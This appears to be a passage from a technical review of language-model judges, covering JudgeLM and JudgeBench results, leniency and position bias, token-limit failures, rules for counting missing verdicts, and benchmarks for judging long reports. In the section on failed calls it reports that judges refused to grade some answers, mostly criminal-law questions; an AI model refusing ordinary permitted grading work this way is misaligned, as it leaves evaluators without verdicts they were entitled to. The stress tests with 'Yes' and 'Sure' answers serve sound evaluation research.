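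In the first version of their study, which tested nine language-model judges, Thakur and colleagues found that JudgeLM ranked models as well as "contains" did and better than GPT-4 Turbo. In the later version, GPT-4 Turbo reaches 0.98 and overtakes JudgeLM. With only nine models to rank, one or two swaps in the order decide such comparisons.

Most of the judges looked good when measured by percent agreement. The 8B version of Llama 3 agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59, partly because people had marked about 70% of the answers correct. It gave one of the Llama 2 chat models a score of 82.75%, compared with 56.5% from people.

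The same gap appears between current judges. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B graded the same answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 92.7% to 94.5% of the items that needed a judge, but the kappas were only 0.53 to 0.64, because most items pass and chance alone gives about 85% agreement. The three judges still ranked the 14 tested models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

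### Leniency and obvious mistakes

Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency with a model of guessing. In this model, a judge grades an answer correctly with probability P<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise it guesses, marking the answer correct with probability P<sub>+</sub> without regard to its content. They calculated both probabilities from how often the judge accepted correct and incorrect answers, and they treat a P<sub>+</sub> above 0.5 as a sign of leniency. P<sub>+</sub> was 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo.

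A different threshold applies if the concern is inflated scores. If the true share of correct answers is s, the judge reports a score of

sP<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)P<sub>+</sub>

This equals s, about 0.70 here, when P<sub>+</sub> equals s. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.69 therefore implies almost no inflation, and it scored seven of the nine models slightly lower than the humans did.

JudgeLM's published P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19 would make it very strict, but its average score was 74.5%, above the human average of 69.75%. With its P<sub>c</sub> of 0.68, the formula gives an average of only about 54%. A P<sub>+</sub> of 0.81 (1 − 0.19) would give 73%, so the published figure may be the probability of saying "incorrect".

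Some current judges tend to be too strict. In a comparison with legal experts in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 items for every item it wrongly passed, while the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed 3.2 to 3.3. The developers chose GPT-5.4 even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa (0.726 against 0.715). An answer in their benchmark has to pass every item, so one-sided errors add up quickly.

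In the trivia experiment, even the best judges often failed to catch underspecified answers. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counts as wrong because it doesn't say which Edward or Mary. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 33.9% of underspecified answers and Llama 3 70B 23.3%, though both caught over 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. Human markers had instructions to treat underspecified answers as incorrect, but the basic judge prompt left this out.

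The researchers also submitted answers copied word for word from the reference list, and many judges rejected some of them. Accepting exact matches in code before calling the judge would prevent this error. In other trials they answered every question with "Yes" or "Sure", and Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of these answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that an irrelevant answer may lead a judge to grade one of the references instead, but they did not test this.

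Smaller judges were also sensitive to the order of the references. Llama 2 7B accepted "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen with the reference list in one order and rejected it with the list in another. Some small judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the list. Later researchers studied this problem by altering the references.

### Trained judges outside their training tasks

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four trained judges on each other's test sets and on several outside ones in *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*, a retitled version of their *Empirical Study*. The table compares JudgeLM-7B with a late-2023 version of GPT-4. LLMBar consists of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent.

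| Test | JudgeLM-7B (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test set | 78.98 | 85.28 |
| PandaLM's test set | 68.17 | 74.07 |
| Auto-J's test set | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| MT-Bench, conversations with several turns | 48.7 | 66.9 |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 62.0 | 93.5 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs (four sets) | 23.1 to 46.8 | 64.2 to 76.6 |
| SALAD-Bench, choosing the safer answer | 82.45 | 100 |

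On PandaLM's test set, which also consists of single-turn pairs, JudgeLM was no further behind GPT-4 than on its own test set. The gap was much larger on MT-Bench and LLMBar. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, JudgeLM scored well below the 50% that guessing would give. These scores and the JudgeBench results suggest that JudgeLM relied heavily on how an answer looks. It has little basis for choosing between answers that look alike, and it tends to choose the wrong answer when that one looks better.

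Huang and colleagues also tested JudgeLM on single answers, using test sets built for Prometheus, a judge trained to give single scores. With a prompt that left out JudgeLM's usual workaround, which is to put the reference in the first answer's place, both correlations with GPT-4's scores were below 0.4. With the workaround, they rose to 0.649 and 0.610, so JudgeLM's single-answer mode is usable, but only with the reference in that place. These correlations were higher than GPT-3.5's (0.636 and 0.563) but lower than those of the late-2023 GPT-4 (0.742 and 0.743).

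Adding worked examples or more specific instructions to the prompt did not help the trained judges. With two to four examples, JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 78.98% to 68.57% on its own test set and from 68.17% to 41.14% on PandaLM's. Among general models, examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 6 points on PandaLM's set but lowered GPT-4's by 9 points. Auto-J did no better when asked to look specifically for invented facts than with its ordinary prompt, which suggests that it did not follow the new instruction.

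Huang and colleagues conclude that training turns a general model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a text classifier that cannot write answers and is about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B, on JudgeLM's data. It reached 81.30% on JudgeLM's test set, compared with 82.44% for a Vicuna-7B that they trained to write its verdicts. The two models' verdicts also resembled each other more than either resembled GPT-4's. A model evidently doesn't need to write or reason to do well on that test set, so a high score there is weak evidence of a general ability to grade.

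They also looked for a way to tell when a trained judge is reliable. Their indicator averages the judge's uncertainty about each token in its response, then subtracts the same figure for the untrained base model. On the half of PandaLM's test set where the indicator was most favourable, JudgeLM-7B was right 79.76% of the time, against 67.54% on a random half. A user could therefore keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to people. For JudgeLM, the uncertainty figure worked about as well without the subtraction, so the base model isn't always needed.

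### Newer trained judges and current scores

These limits don't apply equally to every trained judge. In 2024, the developer Skywork trained judges from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. On JudgeBench, the 8B judge scored 53.43%, against 40.86% for the same Llama model with only a prompt, and the 70B judge scored 57.43%, against 52.29%. The trained and untrained models used different prompts, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but it suggests that good training data can improve a judge, especially a small one, on hard questions.

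Prometheus2-7b also beat its base model, by 34.86% to 7.43%, but this margin is less impressive than it looks because the base model picked the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts. A judge that picks the first answer that often can score very little under the two-order rule.

The Skywork judges gave no ties or invalid verdicts, so their scores are easy to convert to the share of individual verdicts that were correct. The 8B judge was right in both orders on 53.43% of pairs and in only one order on 18.86%, so 62.86% of its individual verdicts were correct. Skywork's 8B reward model did about equally well on JudgeBench, at 62.29%. Its score is better compared with the judge's 62.86% than with the 53.43%, because a reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect it, and guessing would give 50%, as it would for individual verdicts.

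Later JudgeBench scores also depend on the counting rule. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) used a rule under which guessing gives 50%. Under this rule, a newer 8B Skywork reward model scored 76.4%, while Alibaba's general models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored 61.1% and 61.5%. The Qwen models had only 64 tokens for a reply, too few to reason through a hard problem. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared small Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning and found that the larger ones had less room to improve through reasoning because they already judged better without it.

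Other published scores are higher. In January 2026, Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a web page that collects results, listed 84.19% for DeepSeek-V3 and 83.87% for a 30B Qwen3 reasoning model. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page lists 93.3% for a system called OpenRS. These scores may not be comparable with the 2024 ones, since the first page lists 80.48% for DeepSeek-R1, while Tan and colleagues measured 73.14%. Scores also depend on how they are averaged. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 86.2% for o3-mini at high effort, which is the unweighted mean of the four subject scores, but the model's score over all 350 pairs is 80.86%.

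Current judges do much better on JudgeBench than those of 2023, but the improvement doesn't carry over to every task. *AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 benchmark with labels generated by a program, tests whether judges can tell if an AI agent has used its software tools correctly. When the judges did not see the correct answer, the strongest commercial models did only slightly better than the others.

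## Inputs that do not fit: token-limit failures since 2024

JudgeLM scored only 25% to 36% on JudgeBench, partly because Tan and colleagues had to shorten many of the answers to fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens for prompt and output combined. Newer judges accept much longer inputs, but they also receive longer material, and those that reason before giving a verdict need more room for output.

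### What fits into 2,048 tokens

Suppose that JudgeLM's instructions take 200 tokens and the question takes 150. Both numbers are only illustrative. The room left for each of two answers then depends on the reference and the output:

| Reference | Output | Left for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 tokens (scores only) | 841 tokens |
| None | 300 tokens (scores and explanation) | 699 tokens |
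| 562 tokens | 16 tokens | 560 tokens |
| 562 tokens | 300 tokens | 418 tokens |

The first row, for example, is (2,048 − 200 − 150 − 16) / 2. The reference length of 562 tokens is the average answer length in JudgeBench. Two average answers fit comfortably without a reference, but adding a reference of the same length makes the call four tokens too long, even if the judge writes only the scores.

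Answers vary in length, and Tan and colleagues found that JudgeBench pairs often exceeded the limit. They calculated their average of 562 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. JudgeLM is based on Vicuna, whose tokenizer has a much smaller vocabulary and usually produces more tokens for the same text, so a reliable length check has to use the judge's own tokenizer.

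JudgeLM's single-answer mode uses fewer tokens than pairwise grading with a reference, because the reference replaces one of the two candidate answers. Under the same assumptions, the reference and the candidate answer could each have 841 tokens.

A call that exceeds a limit can fail in three ways:

- The service rejects the input and returns an error.
- The software cuts the input to fit, and the judge grades what is left.
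- The input fits, but the judge runs out of output tokens before it reaches a verdict.

Rejected inputs and missing verdicts are easy to notice, but a truncated input still produces a normal-looking verdict, so the user may never find out that the judge received only part of an answer.

### What the judge loses when software cuts the input

The damage depends on where the software cuts. JudgeLM's prompt ends with the grading criteria and the score format. Cutting the whole prompt from the end removes these first, then the end of the second answer, and leaves the first answer complete. Cutting from the beginning removes the question, then the reference.

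Tan and colleagues avoided both problems by shortening only the two candidate answers. For JudgeLM and PandaLM, they cut text from the start of each answer, because many JudgeBench answers give their result at the end. On the college-level knowledge questions, for instance, the model was told to finish by repeating its chosen letter five times. In early trials, both judges did better when text was cut from the start than from the end.

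They also allowed JudgeLM only 16 output tokens, which is enough because it writes its scores first, and allowed PandaLM 150. In the budget above, PandaLM's extra 134 output tokens would leave 67 fewer tokens for each answer.

Cutting an answer from the left keeps the conclusion and discards the start of the reasoning. This suits a judge with a reference, which mainly has to compare conclusions. A judge on JudgeBench has no reference and may need the discarded steps to find the mistake. There is less reason to cut an essay or a summary from the left, because it doesn't end with a result.

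A study of code judges gives figures for judging with complete and cut prompts. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judges on pairs of code suggestions for which a developer had already chosen the better one. The suggestions came from code completion in an editor, programming chats and requests to edit existing code. For six judges with short limits, the researchers compared accuracy on prompts that fit with accuracy on prompts that they had to cut:

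| Judge | Limit (tokens) | Completion: fits / cut (%) | Chat: fits / cut (%) | Edits: fits / cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 2,048 | 42.2 / 19.0 | 29.7 / 16.3 | 36.2 / 25.7 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 4,096 | 47.3 / 18.2 | 33.3 / 22.1 | 36.6 / 34.6 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 2,048 | 33.5 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 24.0 | 28.3 / 23.8 |
| Skywork Critic (70B) | 4,096 | 49.4 / 31.8 | 52.1 / 51.1 | 33.8 / 25.2 |
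| PairRM | 2,048 | 53.8 / 48.5 | 52.6 / 50.7 | 50.0 / 45.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 3,000 | 54.6 / 100.0 | 46.2 / 53.8 | 47.2 / 42.9 |

The first four judges are language models that write a verdict. They get no credit for a pair if the verdict changes when the answers swap places, which is why many of their scores are below 50%. PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B are reward models, for which the order of the answers makes no difference.

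Five of the six judges did worse on cut prompts in all three settings. Cutting may not have caused the whole drop, because the cut and uncut groups contain different prompts, and long prompts may be harder even for a judge that can read them in full. The accuracy of a judge with a large context window on the same two groups would help to separate the effects, but the researchers give only a single overall score for the top model in each setting. Some of the groups are also small. For code completion, the percentages for the two judges with 4,096-token limits work out to 4 and 7 correct verdicts on 22 cut prompts.

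GRM-Gemma-2B's score of 100% on cut completion prompts works out to 68 correct verdicts out of 68, which is hard to explain by good judgement. The developer's choice in this dataset is always the second completion, because the researchers kept only such cases to exclude developers who accepted the first suggestion without looking at the other. Any fault that made the judge pick the second answer whenever the prompt was cut would therefore produce a perfect score.

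Those 68 prompts also affect the ranking. GRM-Gemma-2B has the highest overall accuracy of the 13 judges on code completion, at 60.8%. On the prompts that fit, it scored 54.6%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's 55.6% on the full set. It may rank first because the other prompts were cut.

### Rejected inputs in a 2026 test

Context windows are much larger than they were when JudgeLM was published, but some judges still reject inputs that others can handle. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models as judges. A decision model returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as "A is better" or "B is better", and writes no text. Jev, made by TypeSafe, is one of them.

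For the long-input test, Subramanian used 243 items from LongRewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a long context and two candidate responses. The items fall into five length groups, from about 4K to 64K tokens. Two of the judges, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have 32K context windows, 16 times JudgeLM's limit. Subramanian counted an item as wrong if a service rejected it as too long or if the call still failed after three retries.

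| Judge | Unanswered items | Accuracy on all 243 (%) | Accuracy on answered items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| d1-ultra | 92 | 45.9 | 73.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 86 | 45.5 | 70.4 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 22 | 63.8 | 70.1 |
| Clef-flash | 72 | 30.9 | 43.9 |

The overall score of 45.9% makes d1-ultra look worse than guessing, although it was right on 73.8% of the items it answered. The higher figure is not a fair estimate for the full set either, because it leaves out most of the longest items. On the two shortest groups, d1-ultra scored 76.3% and 66.1%, and Jev scored 78.0% and 66.1%. The judges were about equally good on short inputs, and the main difference was that Jev could also handle long ones.

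The 22 failures of pplx-flash came from limits on how often users may call the service, not from the length of the items. Its 70.1% is probably a fair estimate, and repeating the calls later could have recovered the missing verdicts. Clef-flash was close to guessing even on the items it answered, so a larger context window alone would not have made it a good judge.

A judge's advertised context window is only a rough guide to which items it will accept. The 32K and 64K groups together contain 68 items, but d1-ultra left 92 unanswered, so at least 24 of those came from shorter groups. Some of the gap may come from tokenizer differences, or from the responses and instructions that each call adds to the context.

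Rejections also changed the order of two judges. On the 216 items that fit within 65,536 tokens (the limit of Kev-4B, another judge in the study), Mercury-Decide scored 72.7% and Jev 69.0%. On all 243 items, Mercury-Decide fell to 64.0% because it failed on the 27 longest, while Jev rose to 70.8%, which implies that it got about 23 of those 27 right. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether a user has to grade the longest inputs.

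### Output that ends before the verdict

With a low output limit, a judge that reasons first can run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, whereas JudgeLM loses only its explanation. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 output tokens for their main prompt, which asked for reasoning before the verdict. If a script could not find a verdict in the output, the judge got up to 4,096 more tokens to finish.

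Subramanian measured how often a small reasoning judge ran out. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 4,000 tokens per judgement. If it had not reached a verdict by then, the software closed its reasoning and required an answer at once, a method called budget forcing. The last column shows what the score would have been if these calls had returned no verdict and counted as wrong:

| Test | Forced verdicts (%) | Accuracy, unforced (%) | Accuracy, forced (%) | Overall (%) | Without forcing (%) |
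|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 32 |
| LLMBar | 26 | 89.6 | 70.9 | 84.7 | 66 |
| RewardBench 2 | 42 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 52 |

On JudgeBench, the same judge could thus have scored 84% or 32%, depending only on what happened at the token limit. Forced verdicts were almost as accurate as the others on JudgeBench but much less accurate on LLMBar. Forcing may not explain the whole difference on LLMBar, because the items that need the most reasoning are probably also the hardest.

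Unfinished reasoning was still useful on JudgeBench, where the same model scored only 65.6% with reasoning switched off. But the median judgement with reasoning took 117 seconds on a laptop, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size.

A judge with a reference answer may not need to reason before giving its verdict. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen and Gemma judges of many sizes on answers from 36 models to 15 tasks with known answers. Judges that reasoned first used more computation but were no more accurate than judges that gave their verdict immediately.

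They also trained an encoder, a type of model that reads text and returns a probability without writing anything. It cannot run out of output tokens, although its input still has to fit. The table gives average accuracy by type of task, with the Qwen and Gemma judges answering immediately:

| Judge | Parameters | Multiple choice (%) | Answers from a passage (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
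| Trained encoder | 0.21 billion | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 33 billion | 66.5 | 44.2 | 61.3 |

The encoder matched judges more than 50 times its size, but it had an advantage because the same model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled both the encoder's training data and the test answers. Still, people agreed with 97.5% of the 3,212 labels they checked.

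JudgeLM's low scores in this test are not mainly a token-limit problem. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if JudgeLM gave it more than 5 points, and JudgeLM-7B evidently gave nearly all answers, even short ones, 5 points or fewer. On ASDiv, a set of short arithmetic word problems, it judged about 18.9% of the answers correctly. Rejecting every answer would have scored about 18.5%, the share that were wrong. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, it scored 26.7%, and rejecting everything would have scored 26.4%. Length may have added to the errors on other tasks, because the tested models could write up to 2,048 tokens, enough to fill JudgeLM's whole limit.

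Reasoning helps more when there is no reference. In Subramanian's tests on JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without. Subramanian then had GPT-5.6 reason through each question once and write a short reference answer. With this reference, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% without writing any text. A short reference in the input can replace much of the reasoning in the judge's output if the reference is correct.

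### How to count missing verdicts

Researchers testing the judge itself can reasonably count a missing verdict as wrong, since a user who needed a verdict would not have got one. But if the judge is grading other models, this rule penalises them for the judge's limits.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, and 100 of them are too long for the judge. The system gets 80% of the 900 short answers right and 50% of the 100 long ones. The judge makes no mistakes on the answers that fit. The system's true score is (720 + 50) / 1,000, or 77%. Dropping the long answers gives 720 / 900, or 80%. Counting them as wrong gives 720 / 1,000, or 72%.

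Now compare this system, A, with two systems whose answers all fit:

| System | Answers too long | True score (%) | Failures dropped (%) | Failures counted as wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 77 | 80 | 72 |
| B | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 0 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

When one system writes longer answers than another, either counting token-limit failures as wrong or dropping them can reverse the ranking. Counting them as wrong can place the system with longer answers below a worse one, while dropping them can place it above a better one.

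In general, let f be the share of answers that fail, a the share of correct answers among those the judge can read, and b the share among those it can't. The true score is

(1 − f)a + fb

Dropping failures overstates this by f(a − b), and counting them as wrong understates it by fb. In the example, the errors are 3 and 5 points. Dropping is more accurate if b is more than half of a, but b is unknown because the judge failed to measure it.

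The failure rate still limits what the true score can be. If all 100 long answers were wrong, A would score 72%, and if all were correct, 82%. Systems B and C both fall inside this range, so the judge's results cannot show whether A is better or worse than either. A system with a true score of 85% would be ahead of A however many of the long answers were correct.

Another option is to recover the missing verdicts. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, which tests what models know about English and Kiswahili, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) used a script to find the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers. If the script failed, a language-model judge read the answer. If that failed too, they left the answer out of the score and reported how many they had left out. The failures came from unexpected formats instead of length, but the figures show how much the counting rule matters.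 The column for failures counted as wrong is calculated from their counts for English:

| Model | Failures dropped (%) | Failures counted as wrong (%) | After recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 | 92.7 | 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.2 | 69.3 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.6 | 38.0 | 48.9 |

The script could not read 34 of Claude's 137 answers, and all 34 were correct. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude's score by 25 points because of formatting. Of the 40 unreadable answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, only 15 were correct, so dropping them would have inflated its score by almost 5 points. No fixed assumption about the missing answers would have produced accurate scores for both models.

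A judge's accuracy score also depends on whether unusable verdicts are counted. Mittal and colleagues report one accuracy figure over all pairs and another that excludes invalid verdicts and those that changed when the two answers were swapped. On the chat pairs, Atla Selene 1 scored 67.4% with these verdicts excluded, ahead of Skywork Critic's 61.9%. Over all pairs, Selene scored 24.4% and Skywork Critic 51.6%. A judge can look accurate under the narrower measure even if it gives usable verdicts on only a minority of pairs.

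A missing score can also decide which answer wins. In one of Subramanian's tests, judges scored 16 responses to each question to find the best one. A script could not read 221 of the 4,800 outputs from the judge Claude Haiku 5.5, and Subramanian treated the affected responses as never ranked first, whether or not they were correct. Some good answers may therefore have lost only because the judge wrote their scores in a form the script could not read.

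### Making the material fit

The simplest remedy is to use a judge with a larger context window. In the 2026 long-input test, the judges' windows ranged from 32K to more than 64K tokens, and several judges, including Jev and GPT-5.6, handled items from every length group. A larger window prevents inputs from being rejected or cut off, but a judge may still grade long text poorly even when it fits.

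Removing text that the judge does not need can also help. Lelièvre and colleagues deleted the tested models' reasoning and sent the judges only the final answers, so that long reasoning could not overwhelm a short answer. This works only when the judge does not have to grade the reasoning.

A judge can sometimes grade an answer without the question. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their encoder that received only the reference and the candidate answer. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% in mathematics and fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice. It dropped from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage, where judging whether two answers mean the same thing more often requires the context.

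Users can decide in advance which parts of a very long record to keep. When Subramanian had judges assess web agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on websites), each prompt contained the goal, every address and action, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of the final page. This keeps some information from every step and treats all the agents alike, unlike a cut at the token limit.

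Splitting a pairwise comparison into two single-answer calls also leaves more room for each answer. In the JudgeLM budget above, one answer could have 1,682 tokens instead of 841. JudgeLM would gain less than this, because its single-answer mode needs a reference, which takes up some of the space. The judge also can no longer compare the two answers directly.

If a judge that reasons first reaches the token limit before giving a verdict, the user can give it a second allowance of tokens, as on JudgeBench, or force a verdict at that point. The user should record which verdicts were forced, since they may be less accurate.

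These fallbacks work only for failures that the software detects. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried using their encoder only when a script could not find the final answer. On multiple-choice questions, this raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using the encoder for every answer gave 97.7%. Most of the script's errors were on answers it had apparently parsed correctly. Silent truncation doesn't trigger a fallback either, because the judge still returns a valid verdict. To detect it, the software has to count the tokens before each call and record every input it shortens.

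## Judging long answers that do fit

Zhu and colleagues tested whether JudgeLM-33B could still use a reference answer contained in a longer text. They inserted each reference answer from their test set into a randomly selected paragraph and gave the judge the whole paragraph as the reference. The questions and candidate answers stayed the same.

| Paragraph around the reference | Agreement with GPT-4 (%) | Swap consistency (%) | Favours first (%) | Favours second (%) |
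|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.32 | 92.37 | 3.62 | 4.01 |
| 50 words | 87.78 | 92.35 | 3.00 | 4.65 |
| 100 words | 87.69 | 91.84 | 2.62 | 5.54 |
| 200 words | 86.77 | 90.48 | 2.70 | 6.82 |
| 300 words | 86.25 | 89.26 | 3.13 | 7.61 |
| 400 words | 85.59 | 89.00 | 2.98 | 8.02 |

Even 400 words are only about 550 tokens, so most prompts should still have fitted into JudgeLM's 2,048-token limit. Agreement fell by 1.54 points with the first 50 words and by another 2.19 as the paragraph grew from 50 to 400 words, for a total drop of 3.73 points. The first drop probably has more to do with the unfamiliar format than with length, since JudgeLM was trained on clean references.

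The fall in swap consistency came entirely from a growing preference for the second answer. With paragraphs of 200 words or more, consistency was below the 91.36% that the same judge reached without a reference. Giving the judge a reference that it has to search for can therefore make its verdicts less consistent than giving it no reference.

### Extending the window

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer context window improves a judge. They extended the window of Con-J, a trained judge, from 32K to 128K tokens, either by rescaling the model's position numbering or by training it further on long texts. Both methods slightly improved its grading of long inputs but made it much worse on RewardBench's pairs of short answers.

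They also tested four other judges on pairs of responses to tasks with long source texts. Below 1K tokens, most did well, and Skywork's 70B judge was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4K tokens, all four scored below 50%. At 128K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on long reasoning tasks. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero suggests unusable replies more than poor choices. The researchers also found that judges often ignored the required format when the input was long. Some of the judges' apparent errors may instead be errors in the labels, which came from automatic metrics such as ROUGE.

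Training on long grading examples worked better than extending the context window. To get reliable verdicts for these examples, Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge each case from only the relevant passages, and then they added the rest of the text back. Training on these examples, together with a second round of training on consistent explanations, raised Qwen3-8B's average on their benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%. The trained judge was still not good, since guessing would give 37.5%.

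### Reports, surveys and stories

In those tests the source text was long. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on long answers. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has candidate answers that average 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench by the same count. It combines six datasets, all with human labels:

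| Dataset | Material | Median length (tokens) | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 9,605 | Three experts scored each report on four qualities |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English | 9,610 | Two annotators scored structure, presentation and bias |
| SurGE | 164 computer science surveys, four per topic | 35,949 | Two experts ranked structure and content |
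| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative texts | 2,179 | At least two of three annotators preferred the same text |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers, correct or incorrect | 1,693 | At least two annotators checked each answer against a reference |
| MA | 90 pairs of clinical reviews | 4,516 | Eight annotators compared the depth of insight |

The judges were Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Each graded with the instructions alone, with a rubric (a list of criteria), with reference material such as an expert's report, and with both the rubric and the reference material. WritingPreferenceBench has no references, because a story has no correct version.

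On VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers the judge correctly marked right or wrong. On the other datasets, it is the share of pairs that the judge put in the same order as the people did. If the judge gives two reports the same score, the pair counts as an error unless the people's scores tied too, so a judge can fall below 50% without preferring the worse reports. These are the averages over the eight judges, in percent:

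| Dataset | Instructions alone | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.5 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 |
| RealDeepResearch | 40.5 | 47.8 | 40.9 | 46.5 |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| SurGE, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| MA | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

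The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, averaged 67.2%. GPT-5.2 was the newest OpenAI model in the test, so these scores don't show what later models can do.

Chen and colleagues found that references helped most overall, largely because of VerifyBench, where the task is to check an answer against the reference. Averaged over the other datasets that have references, accuracy was 51.9% with instructions alone, 53.8% with a reference, 55.5% with a rubric and 53.7% with both. For long reports, a list of what the graders valued was more useful than an example of a good report.

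The rubric helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where it raised accuracy by 16 points. Without it, the judge had to give one overall score using its own criteria. But rubrics lowered accuracy on survey content and clinical insight. Adding a reference to the rubric helped only on VerifyBench and, by a few points, on SurGE content and MA.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) helps to explain why extra material can hurt. It sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. Giving the judge the source document raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the answer, but lowered that share by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the answer.

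### Rankings and failed calls

Chen and colleagues also computed Spearman rank correlations for the two sets of research reports and the surveys. Qwen3-32B with a rubric and without reasoning had the best average correlation, 0.565. Qwen3-Max with a reference, which had the best accuracy, reached 0.549. On these datasets, references made the rankings slightly worse on average. Across all eight judges, adding a reference lowered the mean correlation from 0.40 to 0.37 with instructions alone, and from 0.44 to 0.36 with a rubric.

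Some prompts exceeded the context window, and the judge refused to grade some answers. The researchers counted the answer as wrong in both cases. Most refusals were on criminal law questions in RealDeepResearch. The surveys are the most likely to exceed the window, since the four on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, not counting any reference.

On survey structure, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 15.5% and a rank correlation of −0.04 when given both a reference and a rubric. A complete set of rankings with a correlation near zero would have an accuracy of about 50%, so ties or failed calls must explain much of the gap. On survey content, GPT-4o-mini tended to rank the better surveys lower when given a reference, with a correlation of −0.57 that ties or failed calls cannot explain.

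The order of the two texts also had a large effect on the verdicts. On the creative texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders on 62.0% of pairs, which means its verdict flipped when the texts were swapped. Kimi-K2.6 did this on only 10.6%. Chen and colleagues averaged the two orders, so each flipped pair earned half a point. DeepSeek still had the higher accuracy, 58.4% against 55.9%, because it was right more often on the pairs where its verdict held.

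### The effect of answer length

Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four equal groups by answer length and tested four of the stronger judges with instructions alone. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but on DeepResearch Bench it peaked in the second-shortest group. On the creative texts, some judges did better with longer answers, and on the clinical reviews, the judges showed no common trend.

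Differences between datasets are also hard to attribute to length. DeepResearch Bench and RealDeepResearch have almost the same median length, yet accuracy with instructions alone was 14 points lower on RealDeepResearch. Its reports keep their tables, figures and layout, and its annotators scored different qualities. It also has 16 reports per task instead of four, which probably produces more pairs that are nearly equal.

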